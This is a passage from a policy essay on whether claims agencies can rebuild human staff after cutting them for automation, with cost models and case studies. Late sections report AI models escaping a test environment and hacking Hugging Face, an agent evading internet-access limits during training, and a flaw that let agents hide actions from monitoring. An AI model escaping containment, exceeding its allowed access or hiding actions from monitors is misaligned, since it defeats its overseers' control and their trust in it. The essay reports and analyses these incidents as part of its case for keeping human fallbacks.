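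But some unsuccessful cases are missing too. Some agencies may never try to rebuild because they know they can't afford it. Their claimants wait longer or give up, but audits record no failed reversal. An agency can also make wrong decisions for years without anyone noticing, as happened with apportionment in Australia. So the published cases could make reversal look either harder or easier than it usually is.

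To make a fair estimate, researchers would list the agencies that adopted similar software before anyone knew the results, then follow staffing, error rates and waiting times in all of them. Wu and Meyer did something close to this within Indiana by comparing counties that had received the software with counties that had not. To extend the method to every state, researchers would also need records of how many caseworkers each office lost and how many it later tried to hire back.

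## When is a cut quickly reversed, and what keeps it reversible?

Some organisations reverse a cut within weeks. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because an AI "voice bot" would answer calls to its customer inquiry line. By 21 August, after a three-week review, it had decided to keep those 45 jobs (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

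The bank had said the bot was reducing calls to its staff, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union had an interest in claiming a victory, but the bank also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it didn't need the 45 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the workers could stay or take a voluntary buyout.

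CBA could act quickly because the 45 people apparently still worked there. It didn't have to recruit or train anyone, and it was still paying their salaries. The case shows that a reversal is much easier if managers find the mistake before people leave, but it offers little evidence on how to replace them afterwards.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example of a quick reversal than its fame suggests, because it added people to a human service it had never shut down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of customer service, Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began testing a group of human agents who could log in and work remotely. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that the company was still outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" it hoped the new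 group would eventually replace. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents.

### Doubling the number of asylum caseworkers

Britain's Home Office is a harder test because it needed people who could interview asylum applicants, weigh the evidence and decide their claims, though it was not reversing a cut made for automation. In December 2022 the prime minister promised to double the number of these decision-makers to 2,500 and clear the older part of the backlog within a year.

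The Home Office had 2,510 decision-makers by 31 August 2023, less than nine months later, according to the UK government's *The Asylum Transformation Programme*. Their output also rose, and in four weeks before Christmas they made 20,481 initial decisions, more than in the whole of 2021. The recruits don't account for the whole increase, because the department had also simplified the process and borrowed staff from elsewhere in government to grant straightforward claims. Neal (2024), Britain's chief inspector of borders, also found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 22% of the "decisions" since June 2022 were withdrawn claims.

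To hire so quickly, the Home Office lowered its entry standards. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by a later chief inspector, found that it recruited more than 800 decision-makers between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required. The department also split its nine-week course, so newcomers first learned either to interview or to decide claims, and learned the other skill later. The shortened initial training lasted around three weeks, according to a minister's written answer (Eagle, 2025, *Home Office*). The department neglected support staff as well. One new office had a single administrator for 69 decision-makers and no technical specialist on site to help with difficult cases.

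The shorter course did not make people competent sooner. Managers thought new staff needed an average of seven months to become fully effective, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). Tuckett found that people typically left after about 11 months. By those figures, a typical leaver did only about four months of fully effective work.

The National Audit Office put attrition at almost 35% in 2024–25, while Tuckett gives an annual rate of 42.2% for April 2024 to May 2025. Mass hiring can't be the only cause, because attrition had been about 45% in 2021–22. By December 2025 it had fallen to 22%, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (2026), which summarises a letter to Parliament.

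The quality of decisions was poor for at least two years after the surge. The Home Office wanted 75% of decisions to reach its quality standard, but inspectors calculated that 54% did in the 12 months to October 2025. The department's own figure was 62%. The National Audit Office partly blames recruits who were ill-suited to the work. But managers had also limited interviews to two hours in 2023, which would have affected better recruits too. More than 80% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey thought two hours was too short.

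Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the number of people waiting for an appeal decision rose from 27,000 in April 2024 to around 70,000, and that an appeal took nearly 60 weeks to be heard. Bad decisions may have contributed, but faster decisions would have lengthened the queue anyway. The Home Office made more than four times as many initial decisions in 2023 as in 2022, and the share it refused rose from 24% to 33%. That would produce more than five times as many refusals, even if every decision were correct. Tuckett did not investigate how many decisions failed on appeal because of poor casework.

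The department later gave the Ministry of Justice £29 million so that judges could sit for an extra 6,400 days, officials said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An agency that counts only the recruits' salaries would leave out this cost.

By September 2025 the Home Office had 2,168 decision-makers, 15% fewer than a year earlier, yet it reported making more initial decisions that year than in any other since comparable records began. Either more experienced staff or the higher productivity targets that managers set in July 2025 would explain the record. The hiring surge shows that an agency can double its headcount in under nine months if the government insists, but the new staff took much longer to become competent, as they did in the disability and pension offices.

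### How many laid-off workers come back?

News reports now call the rehiring of workers whom AI was meant to replace the "AI boomerang". The best available evidence comes from employment records rather than from asking managers. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that about 5.3% of laid-off workers had returned to their former employer, based on data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies examined by Visier, a workforce analytics firm. TechSpot's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees* adds that the rate had been steady for several years and had recently begun to rise. But Visier counted layoffs for any reason, so the rise may be unrelated to AI.

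Surveys from 2026 give much higher figures. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that two in three employers that had cut staff because of AI were already rehiring, based on a February Careerminds poll of 600 human resources professionals. Orgvue, a workforce planning company, put the share at 32% in March, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. Careerminds and Orgvue both sell services to employers reorganising their staff, and their results on a similar question differ by a factor of two.

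Part of the gap between the surveys and the records arises because the surveys count companies rather than people. If 100 companies each lay off 100 workers, and 32 of those companies later rehire ten each, then 32% of the companies have rehired but only 3.2% of the workers have returned. This can't explain the whole gap, because about a third of the employers in the Careerminds survey said they had refilled between a quarter and half of the posts. They may have hired different people, whom Visier would not have counted.

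In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected, according to an Associated Press story in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Because the total includes promotions, it is unclear how many of the engineers had left and come back. It is also unclear how common such reversals are, according to the same story, partly because companies may prefer to reverse a cut quietly.

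### What makes a reversal quick

A cut is easier to reverse quickly when the old staff and systems are still in place, or when the work needs only common skills. CBA reversed its decision within weeks, while the staff were still there and the old phone service was still running. Klarna needed a common skill, so it could look for freelancers instead of training specialists for a year. The Home Office had money, political support and a core of existing decision-makers, but its recruits needed a long time to learn the job.

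A claims office can't do much about some of these conditions. Unless legislators simplify the law, an adjudicator will need months or years to learn it. But the office can delay departures, keep in touch with former staff and keep the old process working.

### What the safeguards would cost

The hypothetical office from the beginning plans to cut 40 of its 50 adjudicators, who handle 1,000 disputed claims a week. If each post costs $100,000 a year, the cut would save $4 million a year. Six safeguards would reduce or delay that saving by different amounts.

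| Safeguard | Cost to the office |
|---|---|
| Cut ten posts now and ten more every six months | $3 million in total |
| Keep everyone for three months while the software decides the same cases | $1 million once |
| Keep ten adjudicators on real cases that the software could decide | $1 million a year |
| Have those ten work without the software for four days a year | About $18,000 of staff time a year |
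| Keep a list of former staff willing to return | A little administration, or more if the office pays a retainer |
| Negotiate exit terms with the supplier | Whatever the supplier adds to its price |

Cutting in stages would delay the office's savings by the equivalent of nine months, but it would let managers stop before all the staff were gone. When Indiana stopped the rollout of its welfare reform after 59 of its 92 counties, the other 33 still had their caseworkers. Stages help only if managers check the results before each new cut and leave enough time for errors to appear. After the last of the 59 counties joined, Indiana took eight months to halt the expansion.

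Running both processes in parallel is cheaper for the hypothetical office and tests the software on the whole range of current cases. Canada, by contrast, cancelled the only pilot of Phoenix. If adjudicators check a random sample of 300 software decisions and find no serious error, the office can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Even a rate just under 1% could mean nearly ten wrong decisions for every 1,000 claims, the number the office handles each week. The calculation assumes that the adjudicators can recognise an error and that next year's claims will resemble this year's.

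If the office kept a core of adjudicators, they could teach recruits. Services Australia rebuilt its service quickly, with about ten existing employees for each recruit. At the Home Office, where experienced mentors were scarce, 44% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey said they had received no mentoring. The agencies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that keeping a core works, but it is consistent with the staffing model, in which the number of trained people limits how many newcomers an office can teach.

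The core should decide a random share of all claims, because adjudicators who sit idle lose their skills. A random share would give them practice on both easy and difficult cases, and managers could keep comparing their decisions with the software's. A cheaper alternative is to borrow staff in an emergency. The Home Office tried this in 2023, but the borrowed staff varied in skill, and their own departments could recall them at short notice.

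The office would lose little work by rehearsing without the software, because the adjudicators would still be deciding real claims, only more slowly. They would discover missing forms, unreadable files and lapsed legal powers before an emergency. The Irish hospitals that still used paper coped best when their computers failed, which supports keeping the manual routine in use. However, rehearsing four days a year can't show whether the office could work that way for months.

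A recall list becomes less useful as former staff find other jobs, but many may be willing to return at first. In a survey of more than 1,000 American workers for SHL, a company that makes employment tests, only 6.6% said they would refuse to return to a former employer under any circumstances, People Matters reports. Nearly half would want a significant pay rise, and 43% would want job security in writing. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and few actually go back (5.3% in Visier's data), perhaps because few employers ask.

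Some former staff may be easy to find because they still work in government. Neal found that of the asylum decision-makers who left between January 2021 and October 2023, 32% had been promoted within the Home Office and 24% had moved to another government department. An agency could ask for them back as temporary teachers. Later leavers would be harder to reach, since most of them had left the civil service entirely, according to Tuckett.

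The office would want its contract with the supplier to include readable copies of its records, help with a handover and the right to turn off automatic decisions without losing payments and notices. It would also want enough advance warning to recruit and train people. The 76 days that OpenAI offered Cursor would be far too short to prepare an asylum caseworker, let alone a disability examiner. However, contract terms can't create another supplier, and the lack of one was much of the Post Office's difficulty in leaving Fujitsu.

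### Which safeguards the law requires

Some laws already require parts of this, though often in other industries. The closest to claims work is the American Food, Conservation, and Energy Act of 2008, which covers food aid. States must test major new systems, including by piloting them in limited areas, before introducing them more widely. They must also notify the federal government if they rely substantially more on automation for work that staff used to do, and collect information about any harm to claimants. A pilot keeps the old process running elsewhere, but the law doesn't require states to run both processes on the same cases or to cut staff in stages.

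Australia's Fair Work Act 2009 requires workplace agreements to include a duty to consult employees about major changes. Consultation gives staff a chance to point out a mistake before they leave, but the employer can still go ahead with the cut.

A law can require human review without ensuring that an office keeps enough people to do it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and Michigan requires a person to verify fraud findings, but neither sets a minimum number of trained staff. Aviation rules are more specific about practice, requiring U.S. airlines to train their pilots in manually controlled departures and arrivals.

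The strongest requirement for exit terms is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must test their continuity plans every year and prepare exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. An insurer that buys software to decide claims may therefore need a tested way to leave its supplier, but it could meet the requirement by switching to other software instead of bringing back staff.

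France has something close to a compulsory recall list. Employees dismissed for economic reasons, which can include technological change, have priority for suitable vacancies for a year if they ask for it. A year might be long enough if a fault in the automated system appears quickly, but not if it takes as long to appear as Robodebt's did.

### What is the option to rebuild worth?

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends partly on what managers might learn later. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). If a developer destroys a natural area, nobody can restore it after learning that it was worth more intact. Leaving it alone for now means it can still be either developed or preserved later. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't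 mind taking risks.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business decisions that are costly to undo. In one of their examples, the owner of an oil tanker with no profitable work can scrap it, or lay it up and pay for maintenance in case demand returns. Keeping a core of adjudicators is similar to laying up the ship, although adjudicators can resign.

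Suppose a larger agency plans to keep a core for two years at $3 million a year, or $6 million in total. If the software fails, rebuilding would take two years with the core and five without it. Each year of rebuilding causes $20 million of harm through delayed payments, wrong decisions and extra work, so the core would prevent three years of harm, or $60 million.

If p is the chance that the software fails, the core is worth its cost when:

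p × $60 million > $6 million

The break-even chance of failure is therefore 6/60, or 10%, so the agency only has to think failure is more likely than that. This threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of failure needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Only half of all failures show within two years | 20% |
| The core shortens rebuilding by one year, not three | 30% |
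| Each year of rebuilding causes $5 million of harm | 40% |

The weakest assumption is that a failure will become apparent while the agency still has its core staff. MiDAS decided fraud cases on its own for 22 months before Michigan stopped it, just within two years. But Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Finnish accountants had used their program for at least seven before anyone noticed what they had forgotten. With delays that long, an agency that disbanded its core staff after two years would have paid to keep them and still been without them when the failure appeared.

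The agency could instead decide each year whether to keep the core for another year. That costs $3 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of a failure coming to light that year is above 3/60, or 5%. Managers can lower their estimate of that chance as evidence builds up that the software works, and raise it after a change in the law or a major update. If the core's own decisions expose a fault earlier, the agency saves more than the formula includes.

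Nobody has a reliable figure for p, because the published cases are mostly failures. Another problem is that the $3 million comes out of the agency's budget every year, while claimants bear much of the $20 million in harm. A budget office that looks only at spending could therefore reject a core that would leave the public better off.

### When a reserve is waste

The obvious objection to keeping reserves is that most will never be used. If ten agencies each face a 10% chance of failure, they will together spend $60 million on reserves, and on average nine will not need theirs. They could spend that money on shortening queues instead. Staff whose jobs depend on a reserve also have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and suppliers have a reason to play it down.

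Some unused capacity can do other work. Britain's Ministry of Justice approved the recruitment of extra judges for the Upper Tribunal because of a 2023 migration law, but no longer needed that capacity after the policy changed. The National Audit Office found that the ministry was able to move some of it to the lower tribunal, which had a backlog. Similarly, backup adjudicators are more useful deciding real claims than waiting for the software to fail, though their work still costs more than the software's if the quality is equal.

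The objection is strongest where people are easy to replace. Suppose a call centre also faces $20 million of harm a year, but could rebuild in four months without a core and two months with one. The core would cost $6 million and prevent two months of harm, or about $3.3 million, so the centre would lose money on it even if the software were certain to fail.

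## Does the argument apply to more capable AI?

Most of the software in these cases could do only part of a person's job. Robodebt's software spread a year's income evenly over the fortnights, and Phoenix calculated pay. A more capable AI system might also question a worker and her employer, decide which of them is telling the truth, and write a determination that survives an appeal. If it does this well, an agency has less reason to bring people back. But experienced adjudicators now keep their skills by handling these disputed cases, so if the AI takes over the cases and later fails, fewer people will be able to replace it.

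### Skill erosion across a whole occupation

An office that loses its adjudicators can usually hire some from elsewhere. Suppose ten offices employ 50 each. If one of them cuts 40 and regrets it, the other nine still have 450 trained people, and it needs to attract fewer than one in ten of them. If all ten cut 40, only 100 remain. If all ten then want their staff back at once, perhaps because they bought the same faulty AI, they would have to train 400 people. The hypothetical office with one-year training could grow by 20% a year, and at that rate the ten offices would take about nine years to return to 500 adjudicators.

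Offices rarely adopt new technology at the same time. American states took more than a decade to introduce online and telephone services for food aid. But AI sold as an online service could spread faster because an agency needs few new machines to use it. Judges, lawyers and insurance investigators also weigh conflicting accounts, so agencies could recruit from those professions, unless AI had taken over their work too.

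People who check the AI's decisions might retain the skill of adjudicating cases, but checking can take more expertise than adjudicating did. A reviewer has to notice, for example, that a fluent, well-organised determination rests on a file in which nobody asked whether the worker had objected to her pay cut. Some checks, such as confirming that a payroll record exists, are much easier than deciding a case, but they don't exercise the same judgment.

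*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, discusses this kind of dependence as a risk to human autonomy. According to Inside Privacy, the report warns of automation bias, meaning that people may accept AI outputs even when they are wrong. Computer Weekly says the report also links reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking and memory.

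The report's example of a fading professional skill appears to come from the Polish colonoscopy study, and the later Norwegian trial did not reproduce that study's result. The report is good evidence that many experts consider the risk serious, but it adds little new evidence that professionals lose the skills an adjudicator needs.

### Fewer beginners

Rebuilding a workforce through training takes longer if few people have entered the occupation in the meantime. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among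 young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

AI may not have caused the decline in young workers' employment. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, although the first version of the study had tried to control for other economic shocks. Higher borrowing costs could produce a similar pattern if they hit employers in exposed industries harder, since hiring freezes mostly affect young people. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so any decline that started earlier must have had another cause. Brookings describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage.

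Even if AI caused the whole gap, 19% is far too small to make an occupation disappear. If a profession took in 19% fewer beginners every year and nothing else changed, it would eventually have 19% fewer trained people. A claims agency trying to rebuild would find recruiting harder, but not impossible. The gap also isn't specific to claims work, and because it compares groups of young workers, it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs.

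The decline could reinforce itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls one way this could happen "anticipatory disinvestment". If employers expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage then becomes a reason to automate, whether or not the AI is ready. Similarly, staff left the Dutch tax administration before the new methods could replace them. But expectations can reverse. If a well-known system fails and wages for adjudicators rise, more people will want to train.

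### AI as teacher and record-keeper

More capable AI could also greatly shorten training. The hypothetical office with 80 trained adjudicators needed five years to reach 200, mainly because each experienced person could teach only a limited number of newcomers. If an AI tutor removed that limit, the office could take on 189 trainees at once. With 15% of the trained staff leaving and 70% of the trainees finishing, it would have 200 trained adjudicators after one year.

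AI tutoring is probably the best reason to expect easier reversals, but it assumes that trainees learn as well from the tutor as from a colleague. The tutor would also have to be free of the fault that led the office to switch off the AI. If the AI had been accepting employers' accounts too readily, a tutor built on the same model might teach 189 people to do the same. The office would still need some experienced adjudicators to check the lessons and score some of the trainees' decisions.

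AI could also help preserve the manual fallback. It could revise the manual after every change in the law and store the facts of each claim in plain language instead of codes. Both would be cheap. But a manual written this way could leave out a step the AI performs, just as the Finnish accountants' program made allocations they didn't know about. An office could check for omissions by having adjudicators use the manual to decide some closed files again, then comparing their decisions with the originals.

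AI can't so easily preserve an agency's ability to handle the volume of work with human staff. Once decisions cost little, an agency may check every claim each month or answer every letter within an hour. People could not keep that up even with perfect instructions. Some of the extra work may be unnecessary, as many of Michigan's fraud cases were, but claimants who have come to rely on a decision within a day may object to waiting longer.

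### A second model as the fallback

An agency whose AI fails may not need people if another company's model can take over. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to build and can't be copied, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. A replacement model could therefore start work as soon as the agency had tested it. Switching models is a good solution when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws its model.

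Adding a second model helps less if both models fail in the same way. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If the second model shares the fault in half the cases where the first one fails, the chance is 1%, which is 25 times as high.

Programs that different people write tend to share faults. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI models also resemble each other because companies train them on much of the same text. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, which became part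 of the training data for later models. Users could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instruction. The harm was small, but the example shows how a fault can spread between suppliers that have no dealings with each other.

The Colorado test is closer to claims work. In that test, a change of method fixed most of the systems' shared weakness on incomplete cases without anyone hiring an adjudicator. So a shared fault doesn't always require people to take over the work, though someone has to be able to recognise the fault.

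### Money and competition

More capable AI could make the budget baseline harder to restore, because it would save more money, so the agency would have to win back a larger sum. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to add to the pressure, because a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, while few comparable rules apply to AI.

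An insurer that keeps reserve adjudicators could face this problem directly. A public agency doesn't compete for claimants, but budget officials may compare it with other agencies. If most American states used AI and one kept people on part of the work, the federal formula for unemployment grants could count keeping those staff as inefficiency.

Governments can remove much of this disadvantage by requiring everyone to keep a reserve, as the EU requires all its banks and insurers to prepare exit plans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because companies gain more by evading rules that cost them more money, and countries that impose them may fall behind those that don't. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. But if AI makes a country much richer, a few hundred reserve adjudicators would take up a smaller share of its budget than they do now.

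### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with more than staffing. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power, simply because AI replaces them in one role after another. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
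2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers and officials.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between systems. Companies that profit from replacing workers can, for instance, use the money to influence laws.
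6. If the systems drift far enough together, people may be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to survive.

Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these governments also become less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

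Claims offices provide a small example of the third step. In 2014, Michigan agency employees warned a law professor that the computer was making bad decisions. Without those employees, claimants would have had to discover the pattern themselves, even though each saw only their own case.

The later steps go well beyond what happened in Michigan or Australia. Both governments made serious mistakes, but courts, journalists and elected politicians could still correct them because those institutions did not depend on the faulty software. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which these institutions might themselves depend on AI, and nobody would be able to reverse the cuts. They give no probability for this outcome. They think people can still prevent it, but they also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

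In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He notes that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and these reactions could slow the process, split it into different paths or reverse it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that people decide whether to take up the possibilities a technology creates.

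The cases of failed automation give Jedlička some support. A union challenged the Commonwealth Bank's job cuts within weeks, and legal action helped to change Michigan's fraud decisions. But opposition often took years to succeed, and in Michigan it restored the rule, though it is unclear whether the staff returned. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that AI could weaken several means of resistance at once, including strikes, because a union has less leverage when its members are easy to replace. Jedlička is right that they say little about how such a conflict would unfold. He himself expects major conflict, and his own list of social forces includes lock-in, meaning a change that is hard to undo.

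### AI companies that depend on their own models

The companies that make AI have gone further than most in handing work to it. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models produced more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that 98% of OpenAI's employees use the company's Codex agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours that people in OpenAI's research organisation work. In June 2026 the agents' total was still lower than the humans'.

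All these figures come from the companies that sell the products. They also measure activity rather than dependence. Engineers who let Claude write most of their code may still plan and review it, and may still be able to write it themselves. An agent's workday may also be worth much less than a person's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

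A better test of dependence is what happens when a company has to stop using its AI. OpenAI has partly done so twice. After its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on its research computers in any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and cleared the other tasks one by one, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused one kind of training for two weeks. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but smaller training runs and customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

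The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. An automatic switch failed to stop it, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped any use of them with software tools, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

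OpenAI ended that pause in training on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying its own use of the models for research also resumed that day.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained how its researchers did their ordinary work during those 11 days. They may have used older models, which the pause did not cover, written more code themselves, or put some work off. The pause therefore can't show whether they could still work at a normal pace without their best AI, and it was too short to show whether they could do so for a year.

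In one part of the work that is public, OpenAI used AI to check whether it was safe to switch AI back on. Teams of AI agents tested the company's repairs by trying to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. But people with the right skills still mattered. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, reported on 22 October that they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

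Neither pause reversed a staffing cut, because the researchers still worked at OpenAI. The pauses are evidence that a company can stop using its most capable AI within days while it still employs its experts, but we can't tell from them how long it would take to replace those experts.

### A 2% chance of failure

If more capable AI fails less often but does more damage when it fails, a reserve of human adjudicators could be worth either more or less than before. In the earlier example, an agency paid $6 million to keep a core of staff for two years, who would prevent $60 million of harm if the software failed. The spending was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 10%.

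If better AI lowers the chance of a failure to 2% and the harm stays the same, the core prevents an average of only $1.2 million of harm, less than the $6 million it costs. But if a failure also does ten times the harm, because the agency has handed over far more decisions, the core would prevent $600 million of harm in a failure. The break-even chance then falls to 6/600, or 1%. At 2%, the core prevents an average of $12 million, twice what it costs.

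Both the 2% and the tenfold harm are invented, and several changes would overturn the result.

| What changes | Average harm the core prevents | Worth $6 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 million | Yes |
| The chance of failure is 0.5% | $3 million | No |
| A second model can take over in three failures out of four | $3 million | No |
| The core shortens rebuilding by one year, not three | $4 million | No |
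| The core can no longer do the work | Nothing | No |

Smaller shortfalls can add up. If only 70% of failures are discovered while the core still exists, and the core is only 70% as useful as planned, it prevents an average of $5.9 million in losses, slightly less than it costs.

Agencies will also struggle to tell whether the true chance is 2% or 0.5%. Even if 300 agencies each used such a system for two years without a serious failure, they could be only about 95% confident that the chance was below 1%. If they all used the same model, they could be less confident, because one hidden fault could affect them all.

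The outcome in the last row of the table matters most because more capable AI makes it more likely. A core of staff can gradually lose the ability to do the work even if its headcount and budget stay the same. Its members may follow the AI's suggestions too closely, or retire and be replaced by people who have never decided a hard case alone. The work may also become too much for them, for example if the AI comes to weigh thousands of records for each claim and legal standards come to depend on that. Yearly tests without the AI, scored by outside adjudicators, would reveal the decline.

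If the scores fell and more practice didn't raise them, the agency would do better to spend the $6 million on something else. It could pay for a second AI system built as differently as possible from the first, or set money aside to compensate people quickly after a failure. It could also ask legislators to keep the rules simple enough for a person to apply.
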